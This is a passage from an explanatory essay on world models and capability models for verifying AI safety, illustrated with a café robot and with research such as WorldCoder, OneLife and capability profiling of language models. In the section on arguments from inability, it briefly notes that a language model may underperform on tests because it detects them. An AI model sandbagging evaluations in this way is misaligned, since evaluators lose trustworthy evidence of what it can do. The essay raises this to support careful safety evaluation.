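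Researchers use the word "sound" for two opposite properties of a model. Dalrymple and colleagues speak of a "sound abstraction" when the simplified model covers all real behavior. Roughly, if the agent takes a real step and the resulting state is simplified, the model must be able to reach that simplified state in one step from the simplified starting state. Verma and colleagues call a learned model sound if every transition it allows is possible for the real agent, and complete if it allows every transition that is really possible. Their sound models under-approximate the agent's behavior, and their complete models over-approximate it. A description of pick-item that lists only the successful grip and the failed one is sound in their sense, but a shield built on it would not protect against a drained battery, the one outcome the café owner worries about.

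If nobody can establish a strict over-approximation, a bound on the model's errors gives a weaker guarantee. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification within the model for n steps. The policy then meets the specification in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model is right in 99 percent of cases (ε = 0.01), the guarantee for 100 steps is only about 0.37. Raising it to 0.95 requires an ε of about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 steps. The bound also has to hold for the steps this policy actually takes, so an error rate measured on recordings of other agents doesn't establish it.

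### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they rank specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
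| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | Nothing, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Levels 2 and 3 use causal models, which represent what causes what and so can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened. The two levels differ in what people check. At level 2, they test the generator against examples they already trust, such as models from the scientific literature. At level 3, they check the model itself, so they must be able to read it.

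Level 4 requires a proof that the model covers whatever physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues think that current physical theory is accurate enough for this within known domains, provided the specification also keeps the system inside those domains. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building such models from smaller modules. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

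Level 5 has no world model, just like level 0, but it ranks highest because a rule that holds in every possible world can't fail through a mistaken picture of this one. Few rules hold in every possible world. One could prove from the café robot's program that it never sends its wheels a speed command above half a metre per second, whatever the floor is like. But the program alone can't prove that the robot never moves faster than that, because it might roll down the kerb. Most of the rules people want are about outcomes, and without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

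A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

### Models written by hand

Engineers already write world models by hand where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues mention models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientific simulators of epidemics and particle physics. They expect this method to give the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies, and they place the result at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for most handwritten models. Epidemic simulators, for example, have not been derived from the laws of physics, and a model that experts have read and approved fits level 3 better.

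They doubt that people can write accurate enough world models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the economy or an ecosystem. The alternatives are to have a language model write the world model as a program or to train a neural network on recorded experience.

### Models written as programs by language models

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes between a language model that predicts the next state itself and one that writes code to compute it. According to the survey, the language model's role in the second case ends when the program is written, and other people can inspect, rerun and verify the program independently.

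*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which represents the state as a list of objects with names and positions. The agent first acts at random to collect experience. GPT-4 then receives a sample of the recorded transitions and writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The system runs this function on every recorded transition and sends the failures back to GPT-4 for debugging. It allows up to 50 revisions, choosing each time between improving the best program so far and trying one that it has revised less. A separate planner then uses the finished program to choose actions.

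The program must fit the data, but it must also satisfy a second condition, optimism, which requires it to imply that the agent can reach its goal. When the data leave several possibilities open, the agent picks a favorable one, acts on it and corrects the program if it turns out to be wrong. This is a sensible way to explore a puzzle that restarts after each attempt, but it would be dangerous in the café. If the robot had to bring back a can from the terrace and had never tried to climb the kerb, optimism would favor a program in which it can, and the robot would roll down before knowing whether it could get back up.

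WorldCoder also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that each action has exactly one result. Its programs therefore can't reproduce a record in which pick-item, taken from the same state, sometimes works and sometimes drains the battery. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which learns probabilistic models, could be compared with WorldCoder only on the parts of its test environment that don't involve chance. Later work has removed both assumptions, with mixed success.

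**Chance.** Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, wanted to learn the rules of a dangerous game from a single episode. They rewrote Crafter, a survival game with zombies, tools and raw materials, so that its state is a structured text. An agent driven by a language model explores without any reward. A program then compares each state with the next, and for every change it asks a language model to write a small law in Python with a precondition and an effect. One law might move the player, another a zombie. Many of these laws are wrong, so the system, called OneLife, gives each law i a weight θᵢ, fitted to the recorded transitions. The probability that a feature of the state takes the value v is proportional to

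∏ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ,

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to v, and the product covers only the laws that apply and concern that feature.

Khan and colleagues tested the ability to predict a next state close to the real one, measured by the number of edits needed to correct the prediction, and the ability to pick out the real next state from 7 to 11 candidates. All the other candidates broke a rule of the game. For instance, a character had teleported, or a tool had appeared without the materials for it. The figures in the table are averages over ten trials, and PoE-World is an earlier method for weighting small programs.

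| Method | Real next state ranked first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife's laws and weights | 18.7% | 8.8 |

A model can do well on one column and poorly on the other, which is the best experimental evidence here that closeness on average is the wrong target. PoE-World's weighting needs less than a tenth as many edits as the random model, but it is barely better at telling a possible next state from an impossible one. Fitting the weights improves the ranking but slightly raises the edit count.

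The best model still ranks the real next state first less than a fifth of the time. Khan and colleagues also used it to compare two plans in each of three scenarios, such as crafting a sword before fighting zombies versus fighting them immediately. In all three, the plan the model ranked higher also did better in the real game. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

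The product in the formula may be a poor choice if the aim is safety. If one law with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the product is zero whatever the other laws predict, so a single mistaken law can remove a real danger from the model. An over-approximation would keep any outcome that at least one credible law allows.

**Hidden facts.** A robot often can't see everything that matters, such as whether the terrace door is open. It then has to maintain a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it with every observation. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends program writing to this setting. Its system, POMDP Coder, starts from ten human demonstrations. A language model writes four short programs, for the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the reward, and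 repairs them when they fail on the data.

Curtis and colleagues score a program by an unusual measure, its coverage, which is the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives a probability above zero. A program loses points for leaving out something that happened but not for allowing too much. They list the resulting overly broad models as a limitation because such models make the agent less efficient. For a safety check, though, a model that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow.

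However, coverage counts only recorded transitions. In one test, the agent had to cross a grid with a column of lava. A version that learned only from demonstrations would run into the lava because no demonstration showed an agent dying in it. The full version also learned from the agent's own episodes, which works in a simulator, where the agent can die and start again.

POMDP Coder also needs to be told the hidden states after each episode. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system, Pinductor, scores a candidate program by simulating many possible hidden states and checking how well the predicted observations match the recorded ones. Pinductor gets ten demonstrations and three further episodes. On the lava task it reached the goal in 83 percent of evaluation episodes, against 8 percent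 for a program that the language model wrote in one attempt, so correcting the program against observations matters far more than the first draft. Overall, Pinductor did about as well as DreamerV3, a neural world model that had the same demonstrations and a thousand episodes.

In a task with a gripper that moves along a row of block stacks, Pinductor won 60 percent of episodes, while POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states, won all of them. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to a single rule, which governs what the gripper does at the edge of the row. The demonstrations didn't determine this rule, and further practice didn't reliably correct errors in it. When they sent the language model the same request fifty times, 36 percent of the replies contained an exactly correct model of the task. Programs that fit the same data can give different answers about the next action,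 and an agent that has to be careful can treat such differences as a warning.

### Neural simulators

A neural network trained to predict what follows an action is a level-1 model. It needs no list of named facts, which makes it attractive where nobody can write one. The information it may leave out depends on what its designers trained it to predict, and Wang and colleagues sort the main families of these models by that prediction target.

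Some networks compress camera images into a short vector and predict the next vector. The compression may lose information about a hazard, and such a loss is hard to detect. Others, such as the game-playing system MuZero, predict only what planning for a given reward requires, so they may leave out facts that matter for safety but don't affect the reward. Video generators produce predictions that people can watch, but a video can look realistic even when its physics is wrong. Models of objects and the space they occupy make distances explicit but may miss rare or partly hidden objects. In systems where one network both chooses actions and predicts their results, a single error can corrupt both the choice and the check on it.

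Neural simulators can still be useful evidence, since a simulated crash is a reason to look closer. But a thousand simulated runs without a crash don't amount to an over-approximation of the possible outcomes, because nobody has shown that the network can produce every outcome the world can.

Hybrids are meant to combine the benefits of both kinds. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world in a persistent program, and a neural video model turns that state into images. One could check a rule about the state against the program without using the images, but the result would hold only for the world in the program.

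### What an action leaves unchanged

Readable models face two long-standing difficulties. The first is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of n actions and m changeable facts may need m × n statements about what stays the same, unless it follows the STRIPS convention that unmentioned facts don't change.

Programs use the same convention. A Python function that copies the state and then changes the robot's position leaves the rest as it was. Khan and colleagues' laws make no prediction about features they don't govern. This makes predictions much more accurate with no extra work, because most of the roughly 150 elements in their game states stay the same from one step to the next. The random model needs so many edits largely because it changes elements that should have stayed the same.

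A modeler who forgets that an action can drain the battery produces an under-approximation, and so does a program that learned from an episode in which the battery never died. The cautious default would be to assume that any action may change any fact unless somebody has grounds to rule it out, which is the reverse of the convention.

The café robot's model has three commands (pick up, put down and move) and five kinds of fact, which gives 15 questions of the form "can putting down an item drain the battery?" A person can answer them in an afternoon. Being able to list the questions at all is a real advantage of readable models. But with 150 elements per state, each additional action adds 150 questions. The list also has to cover changes the robot doesn't cause, since customers move chairs and close doors.

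### What could defeat an action

The second difficulty, which McCarthy later named the qualification problem, concerns preconditions. In his example, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and one can always add more conditions. The café robot's pick-item action has four preconditions, none of which rules out a can that is stuck to the table or held by a customer.

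A safety check can avoid part of this problem because it needs only the possible results of a failure, described using the facts in the specification, and not the causes. Whatever goes wrong with the can, the robot will afterwards either have charge or not, and it will be at some location. A model that allows every combination of these results is an over-approximation, and it can be built without anticipating causes such as glue.

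Such a model is also useless, because it classifies every action as unsafe. For the robot to do any work, someone has to rule out some outcomes, for example by claiming that a robot with at least half its charge can't run flat between the red table and the dock. That claim has exceptions, such as an old battery, a thick new carpet, or a customer who blocks the aisle for an hour, so the qualification problem returns once the model becomes informative. The lava and the edge of the row are examples of the same problem in learned models. The rule "Moving forward takes the agent one cell forward" was true in every demonstration but lacked a condition.

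Neural models do not require anyone to write a complete list of preconditions, and they may learn conditions that nobody would have thought to write down, such as whether the floor looks slippery. But they offer no way to see which conditions they have missed.

A practical response is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. The backup has a more limited specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The café robot could compare its battery reading after each drive with the model's forecast and return to the dock as soon as the two diverge. This catches the old battery and the thick carpet even if nobody listed them, because both affect the reading. It doesn't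 help with a kerb that the robot can go down only once, because the comparison comes after the drive.

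## Capability models, and which of their errors are dangerous

A world model of the café gives the result of each movement the robot can make, but the staff want to know whether it can complete tasks, such as clearing the red table or bringing a tray back from the terrace. The answer depends on the robot's planner or trained policy as well as on the café. A capability model records such answers. It can overstate or understate what the robot can do, and which error is dangerous depends on what someone uses the model for.

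### Keystrokes, opportunities, flukes and inclinations

A capability is an outcome that an agent can bring about under stated conditions by its own planning or learned behaviour. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, contrast capabilities with primitive actions, using a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to defeat a monster, Ganon, and use a key to escape through a door. The agent's primitive actions are keystrokes. Two agents with the same available keystrokes can differ in whether they ever defeat Ganon, and an update can change what an agent achieves without adding a keystroke. The café robot's primitive actions are motor commands. Pick-item is a capability, because the policy has to find a suitable series of commands each time.

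An agent can have a capability without an opportunity to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she stood at the service line with a racquet and a ball. A capability model's preconditions describe the opportunity. Locking the soda cans in a cabinet removes the café robot's opportunity to pick them up but not its capability.

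A lucky success doesn't establish a capability either. Anthony Kenny's *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976) argues that the "can" of ability doesn't follow the same logical rules as the "can" of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life still isn't able to hit it. Also, if "red or black" is possible, then at least one of the two must be possible by itself. Kenny's second example shows how ability differs. A person drawing from a shuffled pack of cards is able to draw a card that is either red or black, but she isn't able to draw a red one, and she isn't able to draw a black one.

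A logic from computer science fits both cases. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in 1997, and in their notation

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F dock

means that the robot has a strategy that eventually takes it to the dock, whatever everyone and everything else does. If the trembling of the player's hand counts as a move by the environment, he has no throw that hits the bull however his hand trembles. If the shuffle is the environment's move, no way of drawing guarantees red. Taken literally the test is too strict, since even a champion sometimes misses, so in practice one asks for a high enough probability of success. It can also be too lenient. Once the pack lies shuffled on the table, "take the seventeenth card" may be a strategy that guarantees red, but the person drawing has no way of knowing that. A usable definition therefore admits only strategies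 that depend on what the agent can observe.

Finally, an agent may be able to do something and never do it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and measure them separately from capabilities. In the standard model of test performance, an agent with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

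P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and a determines how sharply success gives way to failure. More capability always helps. With a propensity, there can be too much as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)).

One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50 percent chance and $500 with a 1 percent chance. The middle option has the highest expected value. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach from four propensities to 28.

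The distinction matters to the café owner because a robot that can't do something and one that is trained not to choose it can behave the same way. If the robot never drives onto the terrace during a month, it may be unable to get over the threshold, or its training may have made it prefer the indoor tables. A new reward or instruction could change that preference at once.

### Realizability

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava describe a capability by listing its parameters, preconditions and effects. For defeating the monster Ganon, the preconditions are that Ganon is alive and the player is in a cell next to Ganon's. The effects are that Ganon is no longer alive or in that cell, the cell is empty, and the player is no longer next to Ganon. A STRIPS action has the same form, but here the agent may need many keystrokes to get from the preconditions to the effects, and a different series each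 time.

The description uses the user's vocabulary, which is coarser than the agent's. Many detailed, or concrete, states of the game can fit one description. A capability c is realizable if the agent can reach the stated result from every one of them. With f(s) for the description of a concrete state s, the condition is:

for every s such that f(s) satisfies pre(c), there are actions a₁, …, aₙ that lead from s to a state that fits the result of c.

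Realizability is a strict requirement because a capability must work from every state that satisfies its precondition. For example, the café robot's model might list the capability "return to the dock" with the single precondition "has charge". That precondition holds whether the battery is full or nearly empty, so the robot may or may not reach the dock from the red table. The capability is therefore not realizable, and a waiter who has seen it work a dozen times can't tell this from the description.

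The words "there are actions" require only that some series of actions works, not that the agent's policy would find it. By this condition, a robot with one finger can open any safe with a keypad, because some series of key presses opens it. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava's verbal definition is stricter, as it limits capabilities to what the agent achieves through its own planning and learning. Their procedure for learning a model by questioning the agent also has the agent itself try to get from one state to the next.

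The learned models are provably realizable under three conditions. Actions must have fixed results, the user's vocabulary must be rich enough to state when each capability works, and the agent must be able to get from any concrete state to any other with the same description. None of these conditions holds in the café. Pick-item has three possible outcomes, "has charge" is too coarse, and a robot on the terrace with a nearly flat battery can't get to a full battery while staying there, although both states have the same description.

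### Relying on the robot and guarding against it

A waiter uses a robot's capability model to decide what to ask of it. The model lists "fetch an item from the terrace", with the precondition that the robot has charge. The person who tested this capability did so when a wooden ramp covered the kerb, but didn't list the ramp as a precondition. On a day without the ramp, the waiter sends the robot out for a tray. It rolls down the kerb, can't climb back up, and its battery runs out. The model overstated what the robot can do. The damage here is small, but the same error in a capability such as "stops in front of a child" could injure someone.

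The owner uses the same model to decide where to keep the drain cleaner. In twenty trials, the robot pushed open the door of the cleaning cupboard three times. The modeler left "open the cupboard" off the list because an action that fails 17 times out of 20 is too unreliable to plan with. Here the model understates what the robot can do, and the owner, finding no such capability listed, puts the bottle in the cupboard without a lock. If the robot tries the door once a day and succeeds 15 percent of the time, it has about a 90 percent chance of opening it within two weeks. It may then carry the bottle to a table, because pick-item works on any item.

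Leaving the cupboard off the list was right for the waiter and wrong for the owner. Suppose C is the set of capabilities the robot has and L the set the model lists. The waiter is safe if L ⊆ C and the owner if C ⊆ L, so one list is safe for both only if L = C. A modeler who deletes every doubtful entry protects the waiter but puts the owner at risk. The same conflict arises for the preconditions but not for the results.

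| Part of the model | Error that endangers someone relying on the robot | Error that endangers someone bounding the harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities | Includes one that the robot lacks | Leaves out one that it has |
| Preconditions | Leave out a condition that it needs | Include a condition that it doesn't need |
| Possible results | Leave out a bad one | Leave out a bad one |

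Kenny's point about flukes applies only to the waiter's purpose. It would be foolish to bet on the hopeless darts player, but he could still hit someone standing next to the board, so that person should move away.

One remedy is to store a range instead of a yes or no. For three successes in twenty trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 3 to 38 percent. The waiter should plan with the lower figure and the owner with the upper one. For an untested task, the range is 0 to 100 percent. Most readers of a list will take a missing entry to mean zero, as the waiter would.

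### Operators who can learn the limits

*Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) is about the waiter's problem. The first of its two principles is that an AI system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely. The paper lists four measures of how well a system does this: how wide a range of people can operate it, how easily they can change its behaviour, which tasks it can do, and what safety guarantees it offers.

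These measures trade off against each other. Almost anyone can operate a robot vacuum cleaner, because it does little and can do little damage. An industrial robot often works in an area that people may not enter while it is running, and only skilled engineers change what it does. Both can satisfy the first principle. But the principle has a loophole, because the maker of a dangerous system can always say that an injured operator wasn't sufficiently trained.

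Srivastava's second principle closes the gap by requiring that a system make it easy for its operators to *learn* how to use it safely. "Operators" now means people qualified to start learning, and a fifth measure covers how hard and costly the learning is. Srivastava doesn't require this of every system. It matters most for systems that take on new tasks and change with experience, because no manual can describe their limits in advance. For example, an operator should be able to ask a manufacturing robot in which situations it could build a proposed assembly, and a capability model is one way to provide the answer.

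The principles mostly help the waiter. An operator who knows what the robot does reliably, and asks for nothing else, has learned to use it safely in one sense. But Srivastava also prefers systems that come with conditions under which one can put an upper bound on the expected risk. That bound has to cover whatever the robot can do without being asked, so setting it also requires the owner's list.

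### Capability profiles for language models

Nobody can list the capabilities of a general-purpose language model the way they can list a café robot's, because people can give the model any task they can put into words. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the list with a profile of 18 numbers. They wrote scoring guides for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds. GPT-4o used the guides to grade 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, scoring each demand from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Its grades had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

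To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale, plot the model's success rate against the demand level and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science is 4.3. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave its ability roughly unchanged, so an ability is more informative than a benchmark percentage.

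A 50 percent chance of success is the wrong threshold both for someone relying on the model and for someone worried about its misuse. With an ability of 4.3 and an illustrative slope of a = 2 in the formula for test performance, the chance of success is 95 percent at demand level 2.8 and falls to 5 percent at level 5.8. Someone relying on the model should stay below level 2.8, while someone worried about misuse should consider tasks up to level 5.8. A flatter curve puts the two levels further apart.

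Zhou and colleagues train a small program for each of 15 language models to predict the model's chance of success on a question. The program uses the question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They score the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The average, weighted towards the more accurate language models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on entirely new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that predicted success from the text of the question matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

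*Nature* published the work in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy as about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be a misreading, because in the 2025 version 0.88 and 0.87 are the two models' AUROC values on familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 percent of the forecasts are right.

A predictor can also reach a high AUROC by identifying which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that reaches an AUROC of 0.841 using only fixed properties of a software task, available before any agent starts on it. Such a forecast helps people decide whether to give an agent the task, but it doesn't help them tell whether a run in progress is going wrong.

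The profiles are least useful for bounding harm where the models are most capable. Zhou and colleagues had few very difficult questions, and the best models still answered a good share of those at level 5, so some estimated abilities are above 5, beyond the range of the graded questions. To produce an estimate, they added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight in the fit. This assumes that every model fails at level 20, and no test has measured where between 5 and 20 the strongest models stop succeeding. On new benchmarks, the forecasts also lost more accuracy for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (0.01 to 0.06).

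Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply the method to office work in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupations how important each of 18 capabilities is to their work. They then scored how well each system fits each job. Prunty and colleagues say the scores don't test whether a system meets a job's demands, because the employees rated importance and not difficulty. A firm still needs a pilot to test that, but it can use the scores to choose which systems to pilot.

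Most of these questions need one answer and no action, whereas an agent works in many steps. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) builds two profiles of each of 15 commercial models, one from benchmarks and one from the model's conduct during tasks, then predicts the second from the first. The prediction works on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse as an agent than its benchmarks implied, and the Claude models tended to do better. A buyer who relied on the benchmarks would have overestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an evaluator who used them to estimate the upper limit of the Claude models' agentic capability would have set it too low.

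An agent's ability also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools, memory and instructions. Many combinations of model and scaffold exist. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) includes 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), an agent's ability on coding benchmarks is close to the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the scaffold. If this holds in general, a model that failed a dangerous task with a poor scaffold may pass it with a good one, without retraining.

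### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind argues that the system can't do the harm in question, whatever it might be inclined to do. In the café, the owner might argue that the robot will never serve drain cleaner because it can't get into the cupboard. Her argument has three premises:

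- The robot can cause this harm only by getting into the cupboard.
- If the robot could get in, the tests would have revealed it.
- The robot, its tools and the café stay as they were during the tests.

The first premise fails if a cleaner leaves the bottle on the counter or a customer holds the cupboard door open. In the notation of alternating-time temporal logic, the owner may have shown that ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F inside is false, meaning that the robot can't guarantee getting in regardless of what others do. She needs the stronger claim that ⟨⟨robot, everyone else⟩⟩ F inside is false, meaning that the robot can't get in even if everyone else helps. An AI agent that can't complete a dangerous task alone may also be able to complete it if a person helps with the two steps it gets wrong.

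The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, and seeing nothing happen does little to support it. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that the robot can or can't open the cupboard, and that a robot that can would do so on one working day out of fifty. Even if the robot can open it, there is a 67 percent chance that it won't in twenty days, so twenty days without an opening should lower her estimate that it can only from 50 to 40 percent. If she instead orders it to open the cupboard twenty times, a robot with a 15 percent success rate has only a 4 percent chance of failing every time, so twenty failures should lower her estimate to about 4 percent. A failure is stronger evidence of inability the more likely a capable agent would have been to succeed in the same test.

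A language model may fail such tests despite having the capability, because the scaffold is poor, the prompt is unclear, or the model is disinclined to try, either by training or because it detects the test. Asking the model is no substitute for testing it, since *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task are comparatively unreliable predictors of success. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava prove that their method finds every capability that the vocabulary can express, provided that every capability has some chance of showing up in a run. This result holds only as the number of recorded runs goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee that any finite series of tests will find them all.

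Even well-designed tests can miss rare successes. If an agent fails a task a hundred times in a row, the evaluator can be only about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 3 percent. An agent with a 3 percent success rate has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts after deployment. To show with 95 percent confidence that this chance is below 1 percent, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests, all of them failures.

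Evaluators can sometimes learn more from fewer tests by testing an easier task that the harm requires. If the robot can't push open an unlatched door, it presumably can't open a latched one. This works when the tasks that seem easier to the evaluator are also easier for the agent, which is doubtful for language models. Zhou and colleagues note that these models may solve very hard college mathematics yet get basic arithmetic wrong, and Prunty and colleagues warn that people's intuitions about where AI systems will struggle are unreliable.

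The third premise has to be tested again after every update to the policy, the scaffold or the cupboard, unless the argument is changed so that it doesn't depend on the robot's limits. For example, the café owner can lock the cupboard and keep the key. She then has to defend a claim about opportunity, which is easier to check than a claim about everything a trained policy might manage to do with an unlocked door.

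## Learning a capability model by questioning the agent

The café owner can't lock away everything the robot might reach, so she and the waiters who give it tasks still need a list of what it can do. If the manufacturer doesn't supply one, someone has to work it out by experiment, because nobody can read it off a trained policy. A research group at Arizona State University has automated these experiments. Its programs place the agent in a simulated situation, give it instructions, and record how many it carries out and the final situation. The starting situation and the instructions make up a question, and the recorded result is the answer. The agent doesn't need language or knowledge of its own limits to answer.

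### One entry at a time

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019; conference version 2021) describes the basic procedure. The user supplies a vocabulary of named facts and, for each fact, a test of whether it holds in a given simulator state. The agent supplies the names of its actions. The program must then work out each action's preconditions and effects.

There are too many possible descriptions to try them all. Pick-item may require that the robot has charge, require that it has none, or work either way. It may also make "has charge" true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, since an action that requires a fact to be true can't also make it true, and likewise for false. That leaves seven for each fact. Five facts can appear in the description of pick-item, so pick-item alone has 7⁵ = 16,807 possible descriptions.

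The program therefore determines one entry at a time, where an entry is the role of one fact in the precondition or the effect of one action. Each entry has three candidates. The program takes two of them, asks the agent a question for which they predict different answers, and discards the one that predicted wrongly. Pick-item has ten entries with three pairs of candidates each, which makes thirty comparisons. Discarding a candidate also rules out every full description that contains it, without the program having to write those descriptions out.

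This version of the method requires every action to have a single result, so we assume for now that pick-item always succeeds when its preconditions hold. To find out whether pick-item requires a charged battery, the program starts from a state where the action is known to work, with the robot and a can at the red table, the arm empty and the battery charged.

| Question | Prediction if pick-item requires charge | Prediction if it requires no charge | Prediction if charge is irrelevant | What the robot does |
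|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the can, with charge | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick up the can, without charge | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The first answer refutes the candidate in the middle, and the second refutes the idea that charge is irrelevant. Pick-item therefore requires charge.

The second answer is informative only because the two starting states differ in a single fact. Suppose the program had tested the effect of battery charge before establishing that the robot must be where the can is, and had started the robot at the counter. The robot would have failed at any charge level, so attributing the failure to the battery would have been wrong. The program therefore doesn't discard anything because of a failed run alone. It first looks for a state in which the agent can perform the action, then tests one fact at a time against that state.

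Some questions need several steps. For example, the robot may have to pick up an item before the program can find out what putting it down requires. The program finds such sequences with an ordinary planner. It gives the planner a problem with two copies of the world, one for each candidate. The goal is to make the copies differ or to reach a point where only one candidate allows the next action. Verma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution exactly when some question can distinguish the two candidates.

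The main theorem is that the procedure always ends and returns only models that make the same predictions as the agent's true model. The theorem assumes that actions have fixed results, that the program has access to the whole state, and that the agent's true model can be written in the user's vocabulary as simple lists of preconditions and effects.

In the experiments, the program questioned agents that ran on hidden models from the International Planning Competition. It needed 17 questions for the smallest of the ten domains, which has three actions and five facts, and 535 for the largest, the card game Freecell, which has ten actions and 100 facts. Freecell's model has 2,000 entries, so the program asked roughly one question for every four entries. It also recovered the correct models of two agents that reported states as images, after the researchers had written classifiers to recognise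 each fact. All twelve agents satisfied the theorem's assumption about vocabulary because the test environments came with models written in the same kind of facts. The results show that the search for questions is efficient, but they don't measure how often the assumption holds for agents that other people build.

### Why watching is not enough

An observer could also record the robot at work and look for regularities, but this can go wrong. In an example from *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021), a delivery robot has only ever met blue crates, so a program that learns from its records may conclude that the robot can deliver only blue ones. Asking the robot a single question about a red crate would show whether that is true.

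A question is a controlled experiment because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Changing the starting state shows what an action requires, and telling the agent to perform an action shows what the action causes. Verma and Srivastava point out that some facts can't change independently. In the café, for example, the program can't put a can in the robot's hand and leave its arm empty, so some questions change two facts at once.

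Verma and colleagues compared their program with FAMA, which learns from recorded runs. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more records arrived, so a user could not have known when to stop. It also ran out of memory on two of the larger domains. The records were random sequences of three actions, the same length as the longest questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about learning from an agent doing its normal job. Records of normal work would contain more successes, but they would leave out situations that a competent agent avoids, such as trying to pick something up with a dead battery.

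### Finding capabilities that nobody has named

The basic procedure starts from a list of actions, which for a game-playing agent are only keystrokes. Verma and colleagues' capability discovery program therefore has to find the agent's capabilities first. It works in four steps.

1. It gives the agent random tasks, each consisting of a starting state and a state to reach, and records every state along the way.
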